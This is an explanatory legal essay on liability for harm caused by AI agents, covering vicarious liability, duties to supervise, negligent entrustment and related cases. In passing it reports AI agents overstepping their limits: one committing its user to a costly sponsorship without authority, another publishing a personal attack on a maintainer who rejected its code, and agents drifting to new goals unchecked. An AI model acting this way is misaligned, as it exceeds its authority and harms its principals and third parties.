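# Who Answers for an AI Agent: Vicarious Liability, Duties to Supervise and Negligent Entrustment

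## What it means to authorize an AI agent, and how one person comes to answer for another

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions toward a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Businesses and individuals now let AI agents answer customers, change databases and spend money for them, and some of those actions cause harm. According to Solicitors Journal, in most countries only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognizes) can owe duties or pay damages, and an AI agent is not a legal person. Someone behind the agent therefore has to answer for the harm, but lawyers disagree about who.

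Courts have decided very little so far, and Solicitors Journal found no case that directly addresses the question. Lawyers therefore rely on older rules, which can make employers responsible for their employees, lawyers for their paralegals, and car owners for the people who borrow their cars. They disagree about how far those rules apply to a person who let an AI agent act, and whether that person had enough knowledge and control to deserve the consequences.

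### What an AI agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent can also change things itself by using tools, which are other programs such as a browser, a database or a payment system. There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The OECD, an intergovernmental policy body, describes AI agents in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy and adapt as circumstances change. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines them more broadly in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as AI systems with tools that let them take actions.

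The law firm Baker McKenzie gives the example of an AI agent that responds to customer complaints and issues refunds on its own. Suppose a shopper tells a retailer that a kettle arrived broken. A chatbot could explain the returns policy, while the agent can find the order, check the delivery record, classify the complaint as genuine and send $60 back to the shopper's card. An employee has a chance to catch a chatbot's mistake about the policy before any money moves, but the agent will already have sent the refund by the time anyone notices its mistake.

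Baker McKenzie describes this as a move from content into conduct. It brings in the law on what people do as well as the law on what they publish, including contract, computer access and tort (civil wrongs other than breach of contract). *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers much of that law. The paper identifies autonomy, planning and tool use as the features that bear on liability. It is harder to say who is accountable when a human intervenes less between instruction and result, and a malfunction can do more damage when an AI agent has more tools.

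### Three kinds of sign-off

The approver is the person who signs off on what an AI agent may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the same word for one of five roles a user can take, ranging from the operator, who directs everything, to the observer, who can only watch and press an emergency stop. In that paper, the approver is one step short of the observer and hears from the AI agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action. The approver can also specify beforehand which actions need approval. Signing off on a single action is quite different from setting conditions in advance, and both differ from deciding to use the AI agent at all.

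At the retailer, an employee might approve one refund. The screen shows a name, an amount and a reason, and she clicks yes or no. She knows what will happen if she clicks yes, but she may not know whether the facts on the screen are right, since the AI agent gathered them.

Her manager might instead give the AI agent standing permission to issue refunds under $100 without anyone's approval. The manager then knows the ceiling on any one refund, but not who will get refunds, how often or on what grounds. The permission would cover forty $90 refunds to the same swindler. Ordinary software can at least enforce a dollar limit. If the permission covers "routine" refunds, the agent also has to tell routine refunds from consequential ones, which Feng and colleagues warn may be hard to do reliably.

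The head of operations, who approved the deployment, knows even less about any particular refund. She has seen test results and the seller's description, but she approved the system before seeing the customers, their complaints or any later changes to the system. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that limit how autonomously an AI agent may run. Developers would have to renew a certificate whenever the agent gets new tools or moves to a new setting, since either can alter its behavior. A deployment approval becomes outdated for the same reason. The chain of delegation can also grow very long. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes an extreme case from Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in which an AI agent spreads one task across thousands of subagents and no human can easily reconstruct the decisions afterwards.

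The manager knows less than the employee, and the head of operations knows less still, but each has more power over what the AI agent can do. The employee can only accept or refuse what appears on her screen, while the head of operations can cap refunds, add a second check or keep the agent out of the payment system. Much of the disagreement about fairness is over whether to give more weight to what the signer knew or to what the signer could have changed.

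People tend to move toward broader kinds of approval as they gain experience with an agent. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, newer users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users still watched the agent, interrupting it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, and since August 2026 an automated check has replaced user approval of each action as the default on most plans.

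### The parties, and what can happen to them

The deployer is the organization that puts the AI agent to work for its own purposes (here the retailer). The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent system around it. Often there are several developers, and IMDA's group separates the makers of models, tools, platforms and finished systems. The user is the individual who gives the AI agent its tasks, and may well be the approver too. The injured third party may have no contract with any of them. In law, the principal is the person or organization on whose behalf a delegate acts. The refund agent's principal is the retailer, while the principal of a personal assistant that books restaurant tables is the individual who uses it.

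IMDA's group drew up a working list of what each party controls. Developers control training and built-in safety limits. Deployers set permissions and the procedures for human oversight. The list has no separate entry for approvers. It includes approving proposed actions among the end user's tasks, and failing to review at a designated point among the errors an end user can make. An employee who approves refunds is therefore among those who might be at fault, even though someone else chose the tools, the permissions and probably the approval screen.

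Baker McKenzie reports that a California statute bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame one another.

A person can "answer" for harm in four ways, and each may fall on a different person. A court can order someone to pay damages to compensate the victim, and an employer or insurer can pay them on the wrongdoer's behalf. A professional body can reprimand a member, suspend them or take away their license, sometimes when nobody has lost any money, and nobody else can serve a suspension for them. The state can prosecute, but a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil claim and usually a guiltier state of mind. The public can also blame someone whom no court or regulator ever finds at fault.

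One act can have several kinds of consequence at once. A Californian who hands a car to an unfit minor faces a claim from anyone the minor injures and possibly a criminal charge, according to Shouse Law Group's *Negligent Entrustment*. One kind of consequence can also apply without another. Hong Kong's banking regulator tells bank boards that they remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions, but Solicitors Journal cautions that accountability to a regulator does not settle who is legally liable for a loss. A rule that makes the company pay damages can still leave the approver's license, liberty and reputation at risk.

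### Negligence and strict liability

A stranger who sues for damages usually sues for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care owed to another. Suppose the retailer's AI agent emails a shopper's bank details to the wrong address and a thief empties the account. The shopper has to prove four things.

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed this claimant a duty to take care. Between a shop and its customer that is fairly easy to show. It is harder against a company further up the chain: IMDA's group doubted that the provider of an AI agent stands close enough to the strangers it harms, since the provider would then owe a duty to the world at large.
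2. **Breach.** The defendant did less than a reasonable person would have done, for instance by letting the AI agent send customer records outside the firm with no check. A mistake by the AI agent is not enough. The shopper has to find a careless human or company behind it.
3. **Causation.** The loss would not have happened without the breach. If the thief already had the bank details from somewhere else, the claim will normally fail.
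4. **Harm that is not too remote.** A reasonable person could have foreseen this type of harm, though not necessarily the way it came about. Theft is just what people fear from leaked bank details.

Some scholars count five elements because they separate factual causation from "proximate cause", which, as UBC Wiki notes, is another name for remoteness.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, concluded in July 2026 that English negligence law can handle harm from AI. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarizes its view that a careless user of AI will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model will mostly not be liable for uses it could not foresee. Most of the Singapore group also thought existing law could cover many cases. They worried more about proof, because a claimant may have to trace a fault through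 several companies and a system whose workings nobody can fully explain. They also saw a gap in negligence law that better evidence would not close, because the victim bears the loss when an AI agent does harm even though everyone involved took reasonable care.

Strict liability closes that gap because the claimant must show that the defendant caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. In the old English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighboring mine, and the reservoir's owner was liable without proof of negligence. Strict liability for defective products is the more common modern form. Whittaker reports that in England it currently covers AI only inside physical goods. New European Union rules extend it to AI systems that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

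IMDA's members split on whether to extend it to AI agents generally. Supporters wanted victims to be compensated without a long technical inquiry. Opponents objected that it would treat a firm that had invested in testing and safeguards the same as one that had not. The reply was that both firms released something they knew to be unpredictable.

### A delivery driver, a paralegal and a borrowed car

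Under negligence law, people are liable for their own carelessness. Three doctrines can make a person liable for harm that someone else directly caused, each on different grounds.

A delivery driver runs a red light on her route and hits a cyclist. The cyclist can recover damages from the driver's employer, even if the employer hired her carefully, trained her well and kept the van in good order. This is vicarious liability, which means liability for someone else's wrong. It applies only if the driver herself did something wrong and did it within the scope of her employment, meaning that her conduct was connected closely enough with the job. If she is an independent contractor, the business that hired her is generally not liable, and Illinois Legal Aid Online points out that whether she is one can be a question of fact. The doctrine fits AI agents awkwardly. Whittaker notes that in English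 law nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, because it is not a legal person, although an employer can be liable for an employee who uses one wrongfully.

Suppose a paralegal misses a filing deadline and the client loses the case. The lawyer in charge had no system for tracking deadlines and never asked about the file. The lawyer is personally at fault for breaching a duty to supervise, which is an obligation to take reasonable steps to see that a subordinate's work meets the required standard. If the lawyer had a sensible system and the paralegal got around it, that would be a defense to the claim of poor supervision, whereas the van driver's employer has no such defense. The firm may still owe the client money as the paralegal's employer.

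If a man lends his car to a friend he knows is drunk and the friend hits a pedestrian, the lender has committed negligent entrustment by handing over the keys, even if he was at home when the accident happened. Illinois Legal Aid Online explains negligent entrustment as giving something dangerous to a person who the lender knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it and endanger others. Texas Bar Blog's *Absent Respondeat Superior, a Negligent Entrustment Action Should Not Impose Vicarious Liability* (2018) argues that a borrower, unlike an employee, drives for their own benefit, so the lender should pay only for the share of fault that lies in the lending.

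### Four positions and three questions

Lawyers and scholars who extend these ideas to AI agents have arrived at four positions:

- The principal should answer for harm that the AI agent does in its service, whether or not the principal was at fault.
- The supervisor should answer for supervising the AI agent badly, and not otherwise.
- The entruster should answer for the decision to hand power to an AI agent that they knew, or should have known, was unfit to hold it.
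- The approver is the wrong target, because other people designed the system and set its limits, and the signature mainly identifies someone convenient to blame.

These forms of liability differ on three questions. The first is what the approver could foresee when signing, which the entruster's liability depends on heavily and the principal's much less. The second is whether the approver had the time, skill and information to check the AI agent's work, since a duty to supervise is hard to defend if nobody could have carried it out. The third is whom prosecutors, juries and the public blame in practice. If they blame the person who signed, making the company pay the damages only partly protects that person.

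## The view that whoever the AI agent works for should answer, at fault or not

The delivery driver's employer pays for the cyclist's injuries even if the employer was blameless, and several scholars want the same rule for a business whose AI agent does harm. The business would pay because the agent was doing the business's work, and the injured person would not have to prove that anyone there had been careless. Supporters have to explain what counts as an AI agent's "work" and how a business can take over liability from software that cannot be liable for anything.

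### How an employer becomes liable

American lawyers call the rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The usual wording comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so its wording becomes law only where a court adopts it, as the Arizona Supreme Court did with the institute's scope-of-employment test in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*.

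The cyclist must first show that the driver is an employee. Under the Restatement, an employee is someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. An unpaid helper can count. The driver must also have committed a tort. If she was driving carefully and the cyclist swerved into her, her employer owes nothing. Finally, she must have been acting within the scope of her employment, which means doing work the employer assigned or otherwise acting subject to its control.

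English courts decide the same question in two stages, which the UK Supreme Court restated in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses (Appellant) v BXB (Respondent)* (2023). A court first asks whether the relationship is employment or something akin to it. It then asks whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer had authority to do that the court can fairly treat it as done in the course of the job. In *BXB*, an elder had raped a member of his congregation. His position was close enough to employment because the organization appointed him, gave him work and placed him in a hierarchy. The claim failed at the second stage because he was not doing an elder's work at the time and had mainly abused a close friendship. The two had become friends through his role, but the court required a closer link between the role and the rape.

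A 2026 appeal from the Bahamas had the opposite result. Millar's *BXB applied by Privy Council* describes how an immigration officer lied to a superior, got permission to take a detained woman into his own custody, and raped her. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held the officer's employers liable because his job gave him the power to detain people and he used that power to commit the crime. If an employee misuses the powers of the job, the employer can therefore be liable even for conduct it would never have allowed. Under this rule, a business would not escape liability for something its AI agent did just by showing that it had told the agent never to do it.

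### Frolics, detours and independent contractors

Two limits on the rule matter for AI agents. One is the American distinction between a detour and a frolic. A driver who goes a few streets out of her way for coffee is on a detour, and her employer still answers for a crash. If she takes the van to the beach for the afternoon, she is on a frolic, and her employer does not. The test depends partly on the employee's purpose, because the Restatement puts conduct outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

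The other limit is that a business generally doesn't answer for its independent contractors. A retailer that hires a courier firm specifies the result, such as a kettle delivered by Friday, and the firm decides how to get it there. If the firm's driver hits someone, the victim generally has to sue the driver or the courier firm. The UK Supreme Court kept this exception when it confirmed that relationships akin to employment can also give rise to liability. The exception is tolerable partly because a contractor usually has its own business, income and insurance, so the victim still has someone to sue.

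### Why a blameless employer should pay

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, gives the usual reasons for the rule. A principal who entrusts a risky activity to others should in fairness pay for the resulting harm. The principal is also better placed than the delegate to absorb the cost or insure against it, and will choose, train and monitor its delegates more carefully if it has to pay for their mistakes. And a victim who could sue only the employee might find that the employee has no money.

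Suppose a retailer processes 200,000 refunds a year, and a clerk's careless mistake costs the customer $500 in one of every 10,000. Each year, 20 customers lose a total of $10,000. The retailer can cover this by adding five cents to the cost of each refund, while a customer who loses $500 has nobody to share the loss with. Suppose also that a second check on every refund would catch all the mistakes but cost 20 cents each time, or $40,000 a year. A reasonable business might well decide against it. If customers had to prove that the business itself was careless, they would probably lose. Under vicarious liability they only have to prove that the clerk was careless, so the retailer can skip the check but has to pay for the resulting harm.

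This view does not require the richest party to pay. In *BXB* the UK Supreme Court used the idea that an enterprise should bear its own risks only as a final check in a hard case, and held that the organization's greater wealth was no reason to extend liability. Supporters of liability for AI agents therefore need to show that the harm arose from the business's own risks, and the victim's need for money is not enough to show this.

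### The case for treating AI agents like employees

Lior thinks these reasons apply at least as strongly to AI agents. An employee may be short of money, but an AI agent is "inherently insolvent", since it is neither a human nor a corporation and has nothing to pay with. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that a human agent who exceeds their authority can face financial and even criminal penalties. In their example, an agent who is allowed to spend $100 on sending a document but spends $150 would have to make up the $50. Software has no such reason to be careful. Financial pressure can therefore reduce accidents only if the law puts it on the people and companies around the AI agent.

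The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis takes the comparison with employment more literally in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). He proposes that the law treat an algorithm as a corporation's employee, for liability purposes, if the corporation has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The corporation would then answer for the algorithm's harms as if a human employee had caused them. Diamantis worries that companies can otherwise reduce their liability by automating jobs.

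The security technologist Bruce Schneier shares that worry. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he writes that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them", and that the law should treat them that way. A company is responsible for the mistakes of people it hires to write summaries, and it has to honor contracts that a human agent signs in its name. If it could escape liability by blaming faulty AI, it would have a reason to replace its staff with AI even where the AI did the job worse.

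Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, call the underlying principle "tech-impartial" law. When a new technology carries the same risk as the old way of working, the law should neither encourage nor discourage its adoption, and victims should not lose rights because of the change.

Lior would treat as the principal whoever is most able to affect the AI agent's actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in a system's life that will often be the company that designed or trained it, and later, as use spreads, more often the operator or owner. If several parties share control, they would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. This works well for a long supply chain, but the test needs care inside a company. An employee who watches an AI agent all day and approves its actions also monitors and supervises it. A careless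 reading could therefore make that employee a principal, even though the employee does the monitoring on the company's behalf and the company gets the benefit.

### What would count as outside the job

Lior argues that an AI agent, unlike a human employee, has no life or purposes of its own. Because it exists to carry out tasks that people have given it, it has "no frolics to engage in", even when it carries out those tasks in a way nobody wanted. On this view, the scope-of-employment limit disappears, and the principal answers for anything wrongful that the AI agent does.

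In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. Yao uses "autonomous drift" to describe an AI agent changing its own intermediate goals or starting to act without checking with the user. In Yao's view, such drift is a "computational frolic" that ends the user's vicarious liability. The developer becomes strictly liable for designing a system that could drift without any mechanism to bring it back.

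Courts would find the moment of drift by reading the interaction log, the timestamped record of instructions, tool calls and approvals. Yao wants them to classify the particular step that did the harm and to ask four things about it:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, in ordinary means-to-end terms?
- Was the step within the AI agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
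- Did the AI agent cross a high-risk boundary, for example by doing something irreversible, without confirmation?

If the chain exists but nobody authorized the step, the AI agent has used an unauthorized means to an authorized end. It has drifted only if the chain is missing or if it has adopted a new final aim without raising it with the user. Missing or self-serving logs would count against whoever controlled the logging.

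Suppose the retailer's refund agent emails a shopper's bank details to a courier to confirm a refund. Nobody allowed that, but the agent was trying to settle the complaint. A clerk who did the same would be doing her job badly, and her employer would be liable. Yao would instead apply the rules for independent contractors to the AI agent's action, reasoning that the user set a goal and left the method to the agent. Liability would then tend to fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent such wide powers, and on the user only if the user had controlled or knowingly approved the method.

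Yao's leading example of an unauthorized means involves a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay for the sponsorship, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would not treat a general request for access as authority for a commitment of that size. That seems right, although the example is about whether a contract binds the principal. The principal himself lost money, whereas vicarious liability exists mainly to protect outsiders.

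The comparison with contractors is weaker for a business that deploys an AI agent. The Restatement's test is whether the employer has the *right* to control the manner and means of the work. A retailer that can rewrite the AI agent's instructions, lower its refund cap or switch it off has more of that right than it would have over any courier firm. There is also no second business with its own insurance to answer for the AI agent, unless the developer does. Yao's own rule allows for this, because a deployer that set up the AI agent without proper limits can still be liable.

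Drift is also hard to identify. In another of Yao's cases, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work, and had not reviewed the post. Yao describes this as a shift toward drift. But someone reading the log could also see the attack as a way to get the code accepted, which would make it an unauthorized means rather than drift. A court can describe a machine's purpose very broadly or very narrowly, and the operator's liability should not depend on which description the court prefers.

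The English test may be easier to use, because a court can compare the harmful act with the powers the AI agent had without deciding what the agent was trying to do. A refund agent that leaks customer records has misused access that it needed for refunds. If it instead used a flaw in the network to attack a stranger's computer, the connection with refunds would be much weaker. Lior would still hold the principal liable, and that position has some merit, since the stranger had even less to do with the AI agent than the retailer did.

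### The objection that there is no wrong to pass on

All of this assumes that an AI agent can be a delegate for whom someone else answers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected that assumption in its legal statement of July 7, 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the Taskforce's reasoning that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable for the harm. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so no one can be vicariously liable for the harm it causes.

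The American wording has the same problem. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and it makes the employer answer for "a tort committed by its employee". Riedl and Desai note that software, unlike a human agent, never agrees to act under anyone's control. An American court would have to extend the rule's terms to apply it to an AI agent.

The taskforce's statement does not bind any court, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes, although the firm expects it to be influential. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is still "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that the taskforce reached this conclusion through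 the rules on causation, by comparing an AI system to a child, whose independent act usually does not break the link between an adult's carelessness and the harm. But this reasoning helps only a victim who can show that someone was careless, and where nobody was, the victim usually bears the loss.

The law has dealt with delegates who were not legal persons before, so one could dismiss the objection as a technicality. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that Roman law denied legal personhood to enslaved people but still held their owners liable for business they conducted. An owner who had ordered a transaction was liable in full, while one who had only given the enslaved person a fund to manage was liable up to its value. So a principal can be liable for the acts of someone who cannot be sued, if the law provides for it.

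A more substantial problem is that an employer is liable only for injuries that an employee causes wrongfully. If an AI agent cannot act wrongfully, a court has no obvious way to separate its mistakes from harm that a careful human would have caused too. Dropping the requirement of wrongdoing would make businesses liable for more when they use AI agents than when they use people. Lim and Morgan accept that an AI system cannot commit a tort, and propose that legislatures create a form of vicarious liability for AI in commercial settings. Such a statute would need to define what counts as a wrong.

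### Three ways round the objection

The easiest way to hold an employer liable is through a human employee who uses AI carelessly. According to Whittaker, the taskforce sees this as no different from any other wrong by an employee. Suppose the clerk who approves refunds clicks yes on a request that plainly names the wrong account. Her carelessness is a tort committed in the course of her job, so the retailer pays.

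To collect from the employer by this route, the victim must prove that an employee was at fault, and the employee whose name is on the approval is the easiest to find. A rule meant to put losses on the business therefore gives the victim's lawyer a reason to build a case against the person who signed. That employee also remains personally liable, though the victim will usually prefer to collect from the employer. In principle, English law also lets the employer recover the money from the employee, as the House of Lords held in *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957). A victim can avoid some of this by suing the company for its own negligence in choosing, testing or limiting the AI agent, but that takes more evidence about decisions made inside the company.

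A person who owes a non-delegable duty can hand the work to someone else but stays liable if it is done badly, even if no employee was at fault. Mandagere lists an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty in treating patients, and the duty of those whose operations on the highway endanger road users. In the taskforce's example, a National Health Service trust uses an AI diagnostic tool it has bought on patients. If a defect in the tool harms someone, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care that the trust took on. Mishcon de Reya says the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. According to Mills & Reeve, the trust can then seek a contribution from the developer if the developer was at fault.

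This arrangement is much better for the person who signed. The patient can sue the trust without proving that the radiologist who accepted the tool's reading did anything wrong. Unfortunately, the duties cover only certain relationships. They may protect a patient or an employee, but probably not a stranger whose computer an AI agent damages.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a broader solution in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Much of the law already judges conduct by objective standards, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. A driver who was trying her best is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have stopped. Ayres and Balkin would apply such standards to AI agents, which in practice means holding the people and companies that use them to a duty of reasonable care and risk reduction. For the refund agent, a court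 could ask whether a competent clerk with the same information would have sent the bank details to the courier. If not, the court could find that the conduct fell below the standard without deciding what the software intended.

Some torts and most crimes depend on intention, and for these Mukherjee and Chang suggest interpreting intention functionally. They would treat an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. They say this is a way of gathering evidence about the humans who made and used the system, and gives the system no legal status.

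An objective standard deals with the AI agent's lack of a mind, and it distinguishes wrongful from innocent harm, as vicarious liability requires. But it does not make the agent a person who has committed a tort. A court that took the taskforce's view would still need a statute, or would at least have to be willing to hold an employer liable for conduct that *would have been* a tort if an employee had done it. That is a fairly small step in substance, and it would make the employer liable without anyone having to find a careless human first. Of the three routes, this one fits the supporters' reasons best but has the least law to support it.

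### California's AB 316 and the Air Canada chatbot

Yao describes AB 316, the California statute mentioned earlier, as rejecting autonomy as a complete excuse but leaving open how responsibility divides among the user, the developer and the design. The statute is one of two pieces of law that people sometimes cite as though they had already settled whether whoever an AI agent works for should answer even when not at fault.

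AB 316 falls well short of vicarious liability, because it removes one defense but the claimant must still establish a claim. If a retailer's AI agent leaks a Californian shopper's bank details and money is then stolen from her account, the retailer cannot defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own. It can still argue that it tested the agent properly, that nobody could have foreseen this type of harm, that the leak did not cause the theft, or that another company was more to blame. If a human clerk had carelessly leaked the details in the course of her work, the retailer's own testing and supervision would have been irrelevant. The statute also covers anyone who "used" the AI, which may well include an employee who approved its actions. That employee would lose the autonomy defense too, and the statute does not shift the loss to the employer.

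The other is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After a death in the family, a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. This was wrong, and Air Canada refused to pay. As Schneier recounts, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

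The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed the passenger a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on what the chatbot told him. So the airline lost because of its own carelessness, not because the tribunal attributed a wrong by the chatbot to it. Schneier himself reads the potential precedent as a duty of care for the performance of chatbots, which is a concept from negligence law. The decision supports the view that companies should answer for their AI, but it is not an example of liability without fault.

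Schneier's other case, a German ruling of June 2026 on Google's AI search summaries, comes closer to holding a company directly responsible for what its AI produces. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities and rejected the argument that users could check the answers for themselves. Treating the words as the company's own avoids the personhood problem, because liability then requires no second wrongdoer. This approach works most naturally for statements. According to Whittaker, the taskforce takes a similar view of negligent misrepresentation where a company has held out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. It is less clear whether courts would also treat a deleted database or an unwanted payment as the company's own act.

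### The rule reaches the employer, and usually stops there

Vicarious liability falls on the employer rather than the supervisor, which is its most important feature for the individual who signed off. A foreman does not answer for a bricklayer's carelessness merely because he is in charge of her. They both work for the building company, which answers for her carelessness.

A New Mexico document on real-estate salespeople, published by NMOneSource, quotes § 358(1) of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency. Under that section, someone who works for a known principal is liable for what the principal's other agents do only if they were themselves at fault in choosing, overseeing or working with those agents. The accompanying notes call the cases "unanimous".

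Seniority alone does not change this. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), a real-estate company's salesman was accused of housing discrimination, and a lower court held the company's owner, who was also its licensed broker, liable as well. The US Supreme Court rejected that approach because ordinary vicarious liability falls on the corporation as the principal, not on its owners or officers, absent special circumstances.

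If a court or legislature treated the retailer's refund agent like an employee, the clerk who approves single refunds, the manager who gave the agent standing permission and the head of operations who approved the deployment would all be in the foreman's position. The agent works for the retailer and not for any of them, so none of them would be vicariously liable for what it did, however many of its actions they had approved. A victim could recover from the retailer without accusing them of anything.

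This protection is limited because *Meyer* concerned owners and officers who had not directed or authorized the wrong, and a person who approves an AI agent's specific action has authorized that action. If the clerk could see that a refund was going to the wrong person and approved it, she is answerable for her own carelessness, just as she would be if she had sent the money herself. The manager and the head of operations could also be at fault in how they chose or supervised the AI agent. A sole trader, or someone using a personal AI assistant to book restaurants, gets no protection because the person who signs is also the principal and is fully liable under the rule.

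## The view that a supervisor answers for supervising badly: lawyers, paralegals and trainees

A foreman who supervises a bricklayer carelessly is responsible for his own carelessness, and some lawyers and regulators would apply the same rule to people who oversee AI agents.

This view avoids the main legal obstacle to vicarious liability, because the wrong is the supervisor's own and nobody has to decide whether software can commit one. It also ties blame to something the supervisor could have done differently. Its drawback is that a victim recovers nothing from a supervisor who took every reasonable step.

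Lawyers have written this duty down in unusual detail because they have long delegated work to clerks, paralegals and trainees while remaining responsible for it.

### What Rule 5.3 requires

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary professional body, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct that nearly every US state has adopted with changes. Rule 5.3 covers help from people who are not lawyers. Arkansas's version, which the state's highest court set out in *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025), has three parts:

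- (a) Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that an assistant's conduct is compatible with a lawyer's obligations.
- (b) A lawyer who directly supervises the assistant must make reasonable efforts to ensure that her conduct is compatible with those obligations.
- (c) A lawyer is responsible for the assistant's conduct, if it would have broken the rules had a lawyer done it, in two situations. In one, the lawyer ordered the conduct, or ratified it while knowing specifically what it was. In the other, a manager or direct supervisor knew of it in time to avoid or reduce the consequences and failed to take reasonable action.

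Suppose a paralegal backdates a letter so that the firm seems to have met a deadline. A partner who told her to do it is responsible under (c). A partner who found out on Tuesday, knew that a judge would rely on the letter on Thursday, and kept quiet is also responsible. A partner who never knew is not responsible for the backdating under (c), even if the partner should have known, because the Model Rules define knowledge as actual knowledge. A disciplinary panel can, however, infer that knowledge from the circumstances. The panel could still ask under (a) and (b) whether the firm had a system for tracking deadlines and whether anybody read outgoing letters.

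Rule 5.1 puts the same three duties on lawyers who manage or supervise other lawyers. The junior lawyer still has her own duties, and under Rule 5.2 she cannot excuse a breach by saying that she followed orders unless her supervisor had reasonably resolved an arguable question. A paralegal has no law license, so professional discipline falls on the lawyer who supervises her.

These are disciplinary rules. Breaking one does not in itself entitle a client to damages, though the client may use the breach as evidence of negligence.

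Part (c) already contains a test that supporters of vicarious liability for AI agents are looking for. The lawyers' rules don't bind a paralegal, so the drafters asked whether her conduct would have been a breach if a lawyer had done it. The same test would work for software, but the rule's wording is an obstacle because it refers to the assistant throughout as a "person".

If the rule did cover AI agents, different parts of it would apply to different kinds of approval. A managing partner who approves the deployment of an AI agent would have to meet (a), and a lawyer who gives it standing permission to send routine emails would have to meet (b). A lawyer who reads one email and approves it has come close to ordering it, so (c) would apply. But if she approved it from a summary that left out the damaging sentence, she didn't know of the specific conduct, and her responsibility would again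 depend on whether her efforts were reasonable. An AI agent can also finish a task in seconds, so a supervisor will seldom learn of a mistake in time to stop it. Whether she is responsible would therefore depend mostly on the precautions taken beforehand.

### Assistant or tool

Ethics bodies agree that lawyers must supervise AI, but they disagree about which rule requires it. Most start from Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee issued in July 2024. The committee expects managers to set clear policies on generative AI, and supervisors to see that lawyers and staff are trained and follow those policies. These are duties to supervise the people who use AI. The committee also applied its older guidance on outside service providers, under which a lawyer checks things like a vendor's security and confidentiality terms.

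The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) mostly takes the same approach. It applies Rule 5.3 to the company that supplies a law firm's chatbot, and recommends checking references, credentials and security policies. But a short passage near the end invokes the same rule for what an AI agent does on its own, and calls it prudent to require a lawyer's approval for such actions. In the opinion's example, an AI agent told to turn an inquirer into a client sends an engagement letter without consulting the lawyer. In Oregon an attorney-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the lawyer could owe duties to someone she has never heard of. The opinion does not settle whether the program counts as the nonlawyer assistant.

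The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, cover people and software together in one guideline on supervising "nonlawyers, vendors, and automated systems." Another guideline covers AI systems authorized to act.

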